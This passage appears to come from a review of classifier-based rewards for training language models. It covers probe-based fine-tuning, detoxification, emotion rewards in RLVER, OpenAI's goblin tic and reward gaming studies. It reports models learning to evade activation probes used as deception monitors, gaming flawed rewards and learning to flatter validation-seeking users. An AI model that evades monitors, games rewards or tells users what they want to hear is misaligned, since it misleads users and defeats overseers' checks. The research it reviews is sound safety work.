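Their larger experiments used preference reward models instead of toxicity classifiers. They trained a 135-million-parameter SmolLM and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke harmful answers. RePULSe again achieved a better balance between average reward and rare bad outputs. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with prompts optimised to produce harmful answers, although this test used only ten prompts.

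These experiments counted an output as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold, so the evaluation was not independent of the reward. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds by reading samples, and most of the texts that scored below them were very bad. That check makes the results more credible but cannot show how many harmful texts scored above the thresholds.

RePULSe needs about twice as much compute per step, so Zhao and colleagues gave the other methods twice as many updates. RePULSe still did better when training had nearly converged. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, the other methods did much better. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake the other methods with enough training, but lacked the compute to check.

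### Probes that read activations

A text classifier scores only the finished text, whereas a probe uses the language model's internal activations during generation. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes to train a version of Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter Google model, that had no safety training. Each prompt was an instruction to respond to a toxic comment from Civil Comments.

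They did not expect probes to beat a text classifier at detecting toxicity, which is usually visible in the text. They were interested in problems such as deception, where a lie may look like an honest answer but leave traces in the activations. Developers could use a probe to penalise lying during training, but the model might learn to hide those traces and go on lying, which would also make the probe useless as a monitor. Toxicity is a convenient test case because a text classifier can check what the model writes.

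To build a probe, Wehner and Fritz had Gemma write 500 replies and averaged its layer 20 activations over each reply. They labelled the replies as toxic or harmless with an off-the-shelf RoBERTa classifier, then trained a logistic regression to predict these labels from the activations. For DPO, they had the original Gemma write five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and used the reply with the lowest probe score as the preferred text and the one with the highest as the rejected text. In a comparison run, they used the RoBERTa classifier instead of the probe to choose the pairs.

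They also tried supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, which might help a developer train a model on unfiltered social media without making it abusive. The loss was the usual language-modelling loss plus the probe's toxicity score. They could calculate the gradient of this score directly because activations, unlike sampled tokens, are continuous.

The table gives the toxicity rate of the replies and the AUC of three kinds of probe after training. Held-out probes were built before training but not used in it. Wehner and Fritz built the retrained probes after training, from the fine-tuned model's activations.

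| Training | Toxicity rate | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

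(In the fourth row, the first AUC is for probes that took no part in that run.)

Before DPO, the toxicity rate was 23%. All three DPO runs lowered it, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at about 37, so there was no sign of damage to the model's general ability. Unexpectedly, the probes remained accurate after DPO on probe scores but became less accurate after DPO on the text classifier's scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from a probe leads the model to keep the features that the probe uses.

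Their set-up makes this explanation doubtful. The probe scored the original model's replies before training, and DPO then trained on the resulting pairs of texts. The loss never included the policy's activations, so training did not reward the policy for hiding or preserving them. The only difference between the runs was which reply in each group counted as preferred. The classifier run may instead have removed more of the obvious toxicity, leaving toxic replies that were harder for any probe to recognise.

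Chance could also explain much of the difference. Each condition had only one training run, and the toxicity rate was measured on 100 test prompts. The standard error of the difference between 11% and 15% is nearly 5 points, so the classifier run may not really have been better. If the AUCs come from the same 100 prompts, the AUC of 0.770 is based on about 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of about 0.09.

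The runs on toxic comments test evasion more directly, because the policy could lower its loss by changing its activations. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but the retrained probe in the one-probe run reached 0.973, so toxicity was still easy to detect, though perhaps in a slightly different direction in the activations. However, the penalty lowered the toxicity rate by only 3 points, and two runs without a penalty differed by 2 points (38% and 40%).

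AUC can also hide a problem for monitoring. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered the probe's scores without changing their order much. This would barely change the AUC, but a monitor that kept its old threshold would miss more toxic replies. Developers would have to reset the threshold after training, using newly labelled replies.

The same RoBERTa classifier labelled the probes' training data, chose the pairs for the comparison run and measured the final toxicity rate, so the evaluation was not independent in any of these runs. This favours the comparison run, since the probes could only learn to imitate the classifier. The classifier comes from the Detoxify library, whose documentation, *unbiased toxic roberta*, warns that comments containing swear words are likely to be rated toxic whatever the writer's intention. A reply that quotes an insult to object to it might therefore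 be rated toxic.

The results give some hope that training on probe scores need not ruin the probes, but they are weak evidence about deception. A stronger test would use reinforcement learning and have the probe score the policy's current activations at every step. Wehner and Fritz cite a study that did something similar and found that models learned to evade standard linear probes, but not some other types of probe.

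### GRPO for rewriting toxic sentences

A third use of toxicity classifiers is to train a model to rewrite people's sentences to be less offensive. For example, a complaint that some people can do "all the crazy shit they like" becomes "They can do all they want". As with formality, the reward also has to favor keeping the original meaning, because otherwise the model could score well with any harmless sentence.

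Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in two stages. First, the models learned from about 2,000 toxic sentences with human rewrites. These came from a fifth of the training data in ParaDetox, a collection of about 11,000 pairs, after a filter had removed rewrites that strayed too far from the original meaning. The second stage applied GRPO to all the toxic training sentences, without their rewrites. The reward was

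R = 5 × NonToxic(output) + Sim(source, output)

NonToxic is the probability that a BERT classifier trained by the researchers assigns to "non-toxic". Sim is the similarity between sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

The model can learn to preserve meaning even though a harmless but unrelated sentence gets about 5 points and a perfect rewrite gets at most 6. This is because GRPO compares only the four candidates for the same source sentence. If the classifier gives all four the same high score for harmlessness, the toxicity scores cancel and the advantages depend only on similarity. The model therefore learns mainly to remove toxicity while some candidates are still toxic, and to preserve meaning once none are.

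A different RoBERTa classifier, trained on Jigsaw data, scored toxicity on 671 test sentences, and other models scored similarity and fluency. The joint score is the product of these three scores, averaged over the sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% | 65.4 |
| ParaDetox's own model | 90.3% | 85.8 | 89.0% | 67.8 |
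| Llama, supervised on all pairs | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% | 65.4 |
| Llama, both stages | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% | 69.6 |
| Qwen, both stages | 93.7% | 83.9 | 87.3% | 68.3 |

GRPO clearly raised the share of outputs that the judge accepted. The judge is more independent than those in the Hugging Face and probe experiments, because it is a separate model trained on different data. It may still make some of the same mistakes as the reward classifier. Yu and colleagues say that their system handles implicit toxicity poorly, and if the judge also missed it, those outputs would still count as accepted.

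The lead over ParaDetox's own model is less secure than it looks in the table. Yu and colleagues tried eight other settings for Llama, varying the weight on NonToxic, the share of human rewrites and the strictness of the filter, and only one of them beat ParaDetox's 67.8. They apparently compared the settings on the test set, since the final setting's scores are identical in the main results and in these comparisons. Choosing the best of nine results this way probably overstates the final setting's performance.

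The results on two other datasets are stronger. The Llama model's joint scores were 51.3 and 72.7, compared with 44.5 and 68.7 for Llama with supervised training alone and 41.4 and 65.5 for ParaDetox's model. Reinforcement learning probably helps the model cope with unfamiliar sentences, although these figures also come from automatic scorers.

The supervised first stage mattered a great deal. Without any training, Llama refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 test sentences. GRPO alone still left 99 refusals and a joint score of only 52.7. A refusal is harmless text, so it would earn most of the available points under this reward.

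Raising the weight on NonToxic from 5 to 7 lowered the share of non-toxic outputs from 96.0% to 95.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that more weight cannot help because the reward classifier misses some toxicity that the judge detects. That is plausible, but the drop is five sentences and may be noise. Comparing the two classifiers' labels on the same outputs would show how often they differ.

None of these figures comes from human readers. The Llama model scored higher than the human rewrites on every measure in the table, but in the formality experiments a separate classifier also scored a trained model above human writers, and human raters did not. People did rate an earlier system that used reinforcement learning for this task, although Yu and colleagues describe theirs as the first. In *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model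 with supervised learning and then PPO, using the non-toxic score of an XLM-RoBERTa classifier as the reward. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the supervised model, which had already learned to preserve meaning. Human judges in a competition gave the system 0.89 in English, where it came second, and 0.70 in Russian, where it came seventh. Those ratings are independent of the reward, but they apply to the whole system and do not show how much PPO added.

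## Rewards for emotion and personality in chat models

The rewards described so far score the policy's own text, but in a conversation a classifier can also score the user's next message. If a user tells a chatbot that they have failed an exam, a sentiment classifier that scores the chatbot's answer will reward cheerful words, even tactless ones. If the classifier scores the user's reply instead, it will reward answers that people respond to cheerfully, and those may be sympathetic and rather sad.

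*Echo-N1* (2025) scores the model's own text. Its reward for a companion chatbot is the sum of two scores for each reply, one for empathy and one for sounding human, both given by language models. Such scores can be computed immediately for any text. Scoring users' reactions is slower and noisier because it requires people to respond, but the classifier then works on text written by people, as it did in training. Gibberish is also unlikely to get a warm reply from a user, though flattery might.

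### Sentiment in users' replies

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried this with real people. They put more than 40 small dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot responses. They scored each message's sentiment with DeepMoji, a neural network trained on tweets to predict which of 64 common emojis a text would contain. The emojis already in the tweets served as labels, so DeepMoji, unlike GoEmotions, did not need paid annotators. Jaques and colleagues gave each emoji a weight, higher for happy ones and lower for unhappy ones, and the reward was the weighted sum of DeepMoji's probabilities.

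They also tried rewards for longer conversations, longer replies from the user and laughter (the number of times the user wrote "ha"). Another reward depended on whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one. Two rewards were based on the bot's words. One gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark, and the other measured how similar the bot's response was to the user's message.

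Because people cannot answer millions of trial messages, training used only the recorded conversations. The method was Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the future reward for each possible next word, and the bot favours words with high predictions. The bot cannot test overrated phrases in new conversations during training, so the errors persist. Training therefore included a KL penalty, equivalent to β = 2. Without it, a bot trained on a mixture of all the rewards asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?"

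In a further experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a separate bot on each reward, always with the KL penalty. Crowd workers chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The total score is the sum of the five ratings.

| Reward | Text it scores | Quality | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | User's | 2.47 | 3.23 | 15.40 |
| Asking questions | Bot's | 2.29 | 2.60 | 14.71 |
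| Length of replies | User's | 2.11 | 2.55 | 13.70 |
| Improving sentiment | User's | 2.02 | 2.84 | 13.60 |
| Length of conversation | Both | 2.20 | 2.48 | 13.57 |
| Upvotes and downvotes | Neither | 2.14 | 2.42 | 13.00 |
| Laughter | User's | 1.96 | 3.20 | 12.98 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Bot's | 1.93 | 2.52 | 12.43 |

The sentiment bot had the highest total and also drew more positive sentiment from new users. Jaques and colleagues conclude that emotion in users' replies is a more practical source of feedback than votes, which people rarely cast. But the margins of error on the totals are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the sentiment bot's lead of 0.7 over the question bot could easily be chance. The question reward also did well once the KL penalty prevented nonsense, even though it is the easiest to exploit. The table is therefore weak evidence that scoring users' replies works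 better than scoring the bot's.

All the bots were poor, with quality ratings below 2.5 out of 7. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues add that reinforcement learning increased the reward the bots received from users, compared with the original model, but did not improve their quality ratings. The bots did become more polite, cheerful and supportive, and the one trained to make people laugh became the most supportive and cheerful. The team measured supportiveness by counting stock phrases, including "you're not alone" and "you're right".

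### RLVER and the simulated user

A language model that stands in for the person can supply enough reactions for ordinary reinforcement learning. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, trained Qwen2.5-7B on conversations with users played by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Each simulated user has a personality, a detailed problem and a hidden goal, such as getting advice or being listened to. After each reply from Qwen, the simulator reasons about how the user would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The conversation ends after a fixed number of turns, or earlier if the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

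Wang and colleagues call these rewards verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit reasoning. The term usually refers to answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Here a language model still determines how the user feels, with no outside fact to check the result against.

The policy was trained on 500 scenarios and tested on 100 others. Some versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply. In the table, a success is a conversation that reaches the maximum emotion score, and a failure is one that ends below 10.

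| Model | Emotion score | Successes | Failures | Score in casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version nearly matched GPT-4o, which scored 79.9, and lost only about one point on a mathematics test. In casual conversation, which it was not trained on, it improved much less and scored well below GPT-4o's 80.9. DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulator in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that simulator. A language model also rated the trained policies higher on skills such as insight and empathy, but the study has no ratings from people who had talked to them.

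Training without the thinking step was less reliable. Under PPO, the emotion score collapsed late in training and ended at 56.7 on a sample of scenarios, versus 79.7 with thinking. These models also tended to converge on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you".

Wang and colleagues found that training with a stricter simulator made the policy worse. This simulator kept its goal hidden and responded positively only to replies that addressed it. It responded positively to 33% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the ordinary simulator. The PPO model with thinking scored 66.4 when trained with the stricter simulator and 79.2 with the ordinary one. Without thinking, the scores were 19.8 and 61.7. The models trained with the ordinary simulator scored higher even when tested with the stricter one. The likely reason is that the weak starting model almost never got a good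 score from the stricter simulator, so it had little to learn from.

The ordinary simulator, however, sometimes reacts well to general encouragement that does not address the user's goal. During training, praise and empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis stayed rare, even though 250 of the 500 training users had goals that called for advice, analysis or help with self-reflection. Wang and colleagues take the rarity of advice as a sign that the reward kept the model from using it as a shortcut. It seems just as likely that the model used warmth as a shortcut, because warmth earned a fair score from nearly every user.

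A later test is consistent with that. *Can You Break RLVER?* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan et al., 2026) tested the models with simulated users who manipulate, escalate or demand unconditional validation. The PPO model with thinking scored 0.963 for improving these users' moods, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model, but it did no better on a measure of how well a model tracks the user's emotional state.

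### Users who want to hear that they are right

Some of RLVER's simulated users want reassurance more than help. Of the 500 users in training, 66 want the model to agree that they were not at fault, and another 57 want sincere praise for what they did. Together they make up 24.6%, which matches the share of "validation-seeking" users that *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports for RLVER. The policy cannot see these goals. It could learn to recognise such users and flatter only them, or it could become more likely to agree with everyone.

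Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in RLVER's environment, varying the share of validation-seeking users from 0 to 50%. They tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts. Two language models judged whether each reply cleared the writer of blame without naming any fault, and their judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample.

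Before training, the model judged 34% of the writers who were at fault, and 61% of those who were not, to be not at fault. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users raised the share of at-fault writers it cleared by 3 to 4 points. Without such users, that share stayed at 34%.

Clearing more guilty writers could mean that the model had become worse at telling who was at fault, or just more lenient. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of blameless writers that the model clears and F the share of guilty ones, then

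d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more leniency. The original model has a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. By one judge's labels, going from no validation-seeking users to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Converted back into proportions, that means clearing about 50% of guilty writers and 79% of blameless ones. The model could still tell them apart, but it had become more lenient with both.

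Asking the model for honesty hardly helped. When writers who were at fault asked to be told directly if they were wrong, the share the model cleared still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points without the request. Ordinary tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in five of six usable empathy-trained models released by other teams, including RLVER's own, though those models differ from their originals in many ways besides the users they were trained with.

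The scorer may have made no mistake here, since some users wanted to hear that they were blameless and the simulator correctly reported that they were pleased. A more accurate emotion classifier would not fix this. Replacing the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation, made without seeing the user's goal, reduced the effect but did not remove it, because the rating still reflected how happily the users had responded. Zhang and colleagues recommend auditing the mix of users or adding some who reward disagreement. They tested only simulated users, so the size of the effect with real ones is unknown.

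### Goblins in ChatGPT

Rewards for style have also caused trouble in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was too familiar and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming, but mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

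A second analysis connected the goblin mentions to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful, enjoy the world's strangeness and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explained some of this, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause.

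OpenAI researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to go through outputs that models had written during reinforcement learning. They checked which reward signals scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

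Comparing answers to the same task is sensible, because some topics might both suit goblins and earn high scores. But an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and may have earned a higher reward for that. Replacing only the word "goblin" with "bug" or "nuisance" in each answer and scoring it again would isolate the word's effect, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets, not answers, in which the reward favoured creatures. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how large the advantage was. The percentage requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favouring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, 16 or more of 21 would favour creatures about 1% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence if OpenAI had tested a single reward chosen in advance, but it singled this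 one out after looking at the results.

### What kind of scorer it was

OpenAI does not say how it calculated the Nerdy reward. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company mentions only "reward signals from a variety of sources". The scorer may have been a classifier trained on examples of nerdy writing, a preference reward model, or a language model instructed to grade how well an answer fits the personality.

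The remedy would depend on whether the scorer was a trained classifier or a prompted model. A trained classifier might have learned to favor creature words from its examples, and better examples would then help. A prompted model might have reasonably judged that a goblin metaphor is playful. The case is therefore good evidence that rewarding a narrow style can promote an incidental habit, but it doesn't show whether trained classifiers are more prone to this than other scorers.

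The scorer may not have been wrong about any particular answer. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be charming. The problem was that the same joke appeared in thousands of answers, which a reward that scores one answer at a time cannot detect. The wedding parties may have had the same cause. Detecting such repetition requires comparing many outputs, for example by counting which words have become more frequent since training began.

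OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward preferred creatures in particular. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici objects to OpenAI's argument that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. Internet culture could still have supplied the vocabulary, which the reward then amplified. A reader commenting on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post about early attempts to reproduce the habit, adds that fantasy creatures have long been part of programmers' slang. If so, text about goblins is somewhat nerdier than average, and almost any scorer that had learned to recognize nerdy writing might have shared the preference.

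### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training with and without those instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increases would have been very different, so the habit could spread throughout ChatGPT while remaining concentrated in one personality. If mentions tripled in both conditions, for example, Nerdy might go from 2 to 6 per 100 responses, and the rest of ChatGPT from 2 to 6 per 10,000.

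OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer from the Nerdy training. This is plausible because both conditions use the same parameters and nothing in the reward discouraged goblins elsewhere. Another reward that favoured creatures in both conditions would also have produced a parallel rise. Retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI reports no such run.

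In Zhang's experiment, by comparison, some models could see each user's goal during training. They learned to clear validation-seeking users of blame at least 96% of the time. Among guilty users who asked for honesty, they cleared only 3 percentage points more than the original model did. Training thus mostly confined the rewarded behaviour to users who wanted validation, probably because it also included the other users, who responded less well to empty agreement. OpenAI does not mention any reward that would have favoured answers without goblins when Nerdy was off. Teams that reward a style in one mode should probably include the other modes in the same training and penalise the style there.

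Mentions of goblins also spread through the training data. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The reward made playful answers more likely, and some of the answers that mentioned goblins ended up among these examples. A model that learned from them would then mention goblins more readily, even without the reward. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

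### The fixes and GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them from future training and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 was also trained on the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour came from the fine-tuning examples alone.

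Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to Codex's standing instructions. Willison (2026) published the line on 28 April, the day before OpenAI explained the problem. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and allows such creatures only when they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* rightly calls this a workaround, since the instruction suppresses the habit only in Codex and doesn't change the model.

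Some evidence about how common the habit was comes from outside OpenAI. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, gave the models no instruction against mentioning creatures. It published a chart of GPT models' use of words such as "goblin" and "troll" as confirmation of the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written before OpenAI's explanation, describes trying to provoke the habit with short questions, usually asked ten times per model. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post concluded that the habit was probably not a by-product of training on human feedback and suggested that coding might bring it out.

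These tests were too small to support that conclusion. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a set of ten answers will mention them only about 10% of the time. One-word answers also leave no room for a metaphor. The post quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who had come closer by guessing that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training exaggerated their taste. OpenAI's account confirms the exaggeration but does not mention raters.

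Filtering out creature words should work against these particular tics, though it will also remove some harmless text, such as legitimate mentions of frogs. To deal with new tics, which the filter won't catch, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training. Its penalties for a support chatbot include one added at step 117 for elaborately restating the user's last message, one at step 152 for putting dashes between nearly every clause, and one at step 162 for explaining, unprompted, why a technique works.

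## How optimisation exploits classifier errors

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs have a certain style. A classifier flags 90% of these outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a sample of 10,000, it would flag 450 of the 500 outputs that have the style and 475 of the 9,500 that lack it. It would be right about 9,475 outputs, an accuracy of almost 95%.

If the reward is 1 for flagged text and 0 for all other text, and β = 0.2, the optimal-policy formula multiplies the probability of every flagged output by e^(1/0.2) = e^5, or about 148.4, and leaves the others unchanged. Dividing the resulting weights by their total, 14.64, gives the new probabilities.

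| Kind of output | Share before training | Weight | Share under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the style, flagged | 4.5% | 0.045 × 148.4 = 6.68 | 45.6% |
| Has the style, missed | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.03% |
| Lacks the style, flagged | 4.75% | 0.0475 × 148.4 = 7.05 | 48.2% |
| Lacks the style, not flagged | 90.25% | 0.9025 | 6.2% |

The classifier flags 94% of the optimal policy's outputs as having the style, but only 46% have it. Its error rate has risen from 5% to 48%, although the classifier has not changed.

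Training cannot fix this, because the reward is the same for correct and mistaken flags, so only 48.6% of flagged outputs have the style both before and after training. A lower β would bring the share of outputs that are flagged closer to 100%, but the share with the style could never exceed 48.6%. Catching every output that has the style would raise this limit only to 51%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 83%. The limit also depends on how common the style is before training, and would be 95% for the same classifier if half the original outputs had the style. A balanced test set therefore makes a classifier look much safer as a reward for a rare style than it is.

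### Rewards without an upper limit

With a log-odds reward, the size of each error matters as well. Suppose that the classifier gives log odds of 3 to the outputs it correctly flags, 1 to ordinary false alarms and −3 to everything it doesn't flag. One output in 10,000 is a meaningless string that happens to get 10. It would barely affect the accuracy on a test set, but it dominates the optimal policy once β is low enough:

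| β | Average log odds | Outputs with the style | Meaningless strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.5 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 41% | 3% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 28% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

The reward rises at every step, but the share of outputs with the style rises and then falls sharply. Under the 0-or-1 reward, the strings would have made up only 0.1% of the output.

These are optimal policies, and actual training may never reach them because it can reinforce only what the policy happens to write. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a reward to see which ones training would exploit. Policies learned to exploit biases towards certain wording and towards self-praise. There was no exploitation in two other settings, perhaps because the policy rarely produced the favoured behaviour.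 A short run without visible problems is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no serious errors.

### Three ways a classifier goes wrong

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three sources of classifier errors: wrong labels, misleading patterns in correctly labelled data, and text unlike anything in the training data. It demonstrates each with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a grid is valid. The policy was given the first 36 to 80 numbers of a grid and had to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the completed grid was to be valid.

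In a test of wrong labels, the classifier was trained on a million grids, of which 500 were invalid but labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier labelled 99.3% of test grids correctly, yet it accepted all of 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model that imitated the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time. Mislabelling 0.05% of the data was enough to ruin the reward, but only because the errors shared a pattern that the policy could learn.

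In the misleading-patterns case, every label was correct, but 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among their last nine numbers. The classifier scored 99.9% on test data, apparently by checking for little besides this repeat. Early in training, the policy mostly wrote grids without such repeats. These grids earned an average reward of about 0.98, but 92.8% of them were invalid.

A translation experiment had the same problem with real data. Experts had marked the errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and a classifier trained on their marks rewarded each word that it judged free of error. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses unmarked, so "..." was likely to be rewarded. By the end of training, more than three quarters of sampled translations contained one. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In another run the policy overused "conduct",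 writing, for example, that a newspaper had "been able to conduct the military information". In a third it overused "in accordance with". Banning one of these expressions would probably have led the policy to overuse another.

In the experiment on unfamiliar text, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in other numbers. The policy again received a reward above 0.8, although fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. In a summarisation experiment, a classifier rewarded summaries for being faithful to their sources. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, but over 90% of the trained policy's summaries had at most two. A near-empty summary contains nothing false, so the classifier may have been correct to rate these summaries as faithful.

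The experiments used small models. For the Sudoku runs, Pang and colleagues chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest reward rather than the most valid grids, which favours exploitation. They aimed to show that these failures can happen, and their results give little evidence of how often they do.

### The failures side by side

Most failures in the earlier cases fit one of these three explanations. Loss of diversity and spread to other contexts need their own rows because both can happen even when the classifier scores every text correctly.

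| Cause | Failure | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Perspective rated continuations of African-American English prompts as more toxic | Human raters saw no such gap, but nobody traced it to particular labels |
| Misleading patterns | Perspective flagged harmless text containing "gay" | Strong: the word was six times as common in the toxic training comments as overall |
| Misleading patterns | The custom irony classifier of de Langis and colleagues flagged 57% of positive, formal text | Plausible, but untested |
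| Unfamiliar text | The Amazon review classifier rewarded review-like remarks in fiction, and "These These These" once the KL penalty was gone | Published samples |
| Loss of diversity | Stories ended in wedding parties | An anecdote |
| Loss of diversity | Quark, trained only on its least toxic texts, wrote much less varied text | Measured directly |
| Spread to other contexts | Goblins appeared outside ChatGPT's Nerdy personality | Parallel trends, without a control run |
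| Spread to other contexts | Models trained on users seeking validation also cleared guilty writers who asked for honesty | A controlled experiment |

Some failures have more than one cause. Harmless uses of "gay", for example, were also rare in the classifier's training data.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* has clearer measurements of lost diversity and of habits spreading to unscored text, although its reward was a preference model. When a policy was trained as a counsellor, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A policy trained to write stories ended up using the word "galactic" in nearly all of them, whatever the prompt. The habit of naming the Reddit forum that the prompts came from also appeared in the reasoning that the model writes before a story. The share of reasoning texts that named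 the forum rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored them.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise a flawed reward before quality suffers. They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they replaced human opinion with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of texts, then optimised the policy against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

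If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The score is back where it started at d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of n outputs and the policy stays the same. There the gold score followed d (a − bd). They had chosen this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

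Random noise in the proxy can explain only part of this. If the noise is normally distributed and independent of true quality, with a third of true quality's variance, each extra point of reward brings only 0.75 points of true quality, so quality would still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies producing text outside the range on which the proxy was trained, which is Pang's third source of error.

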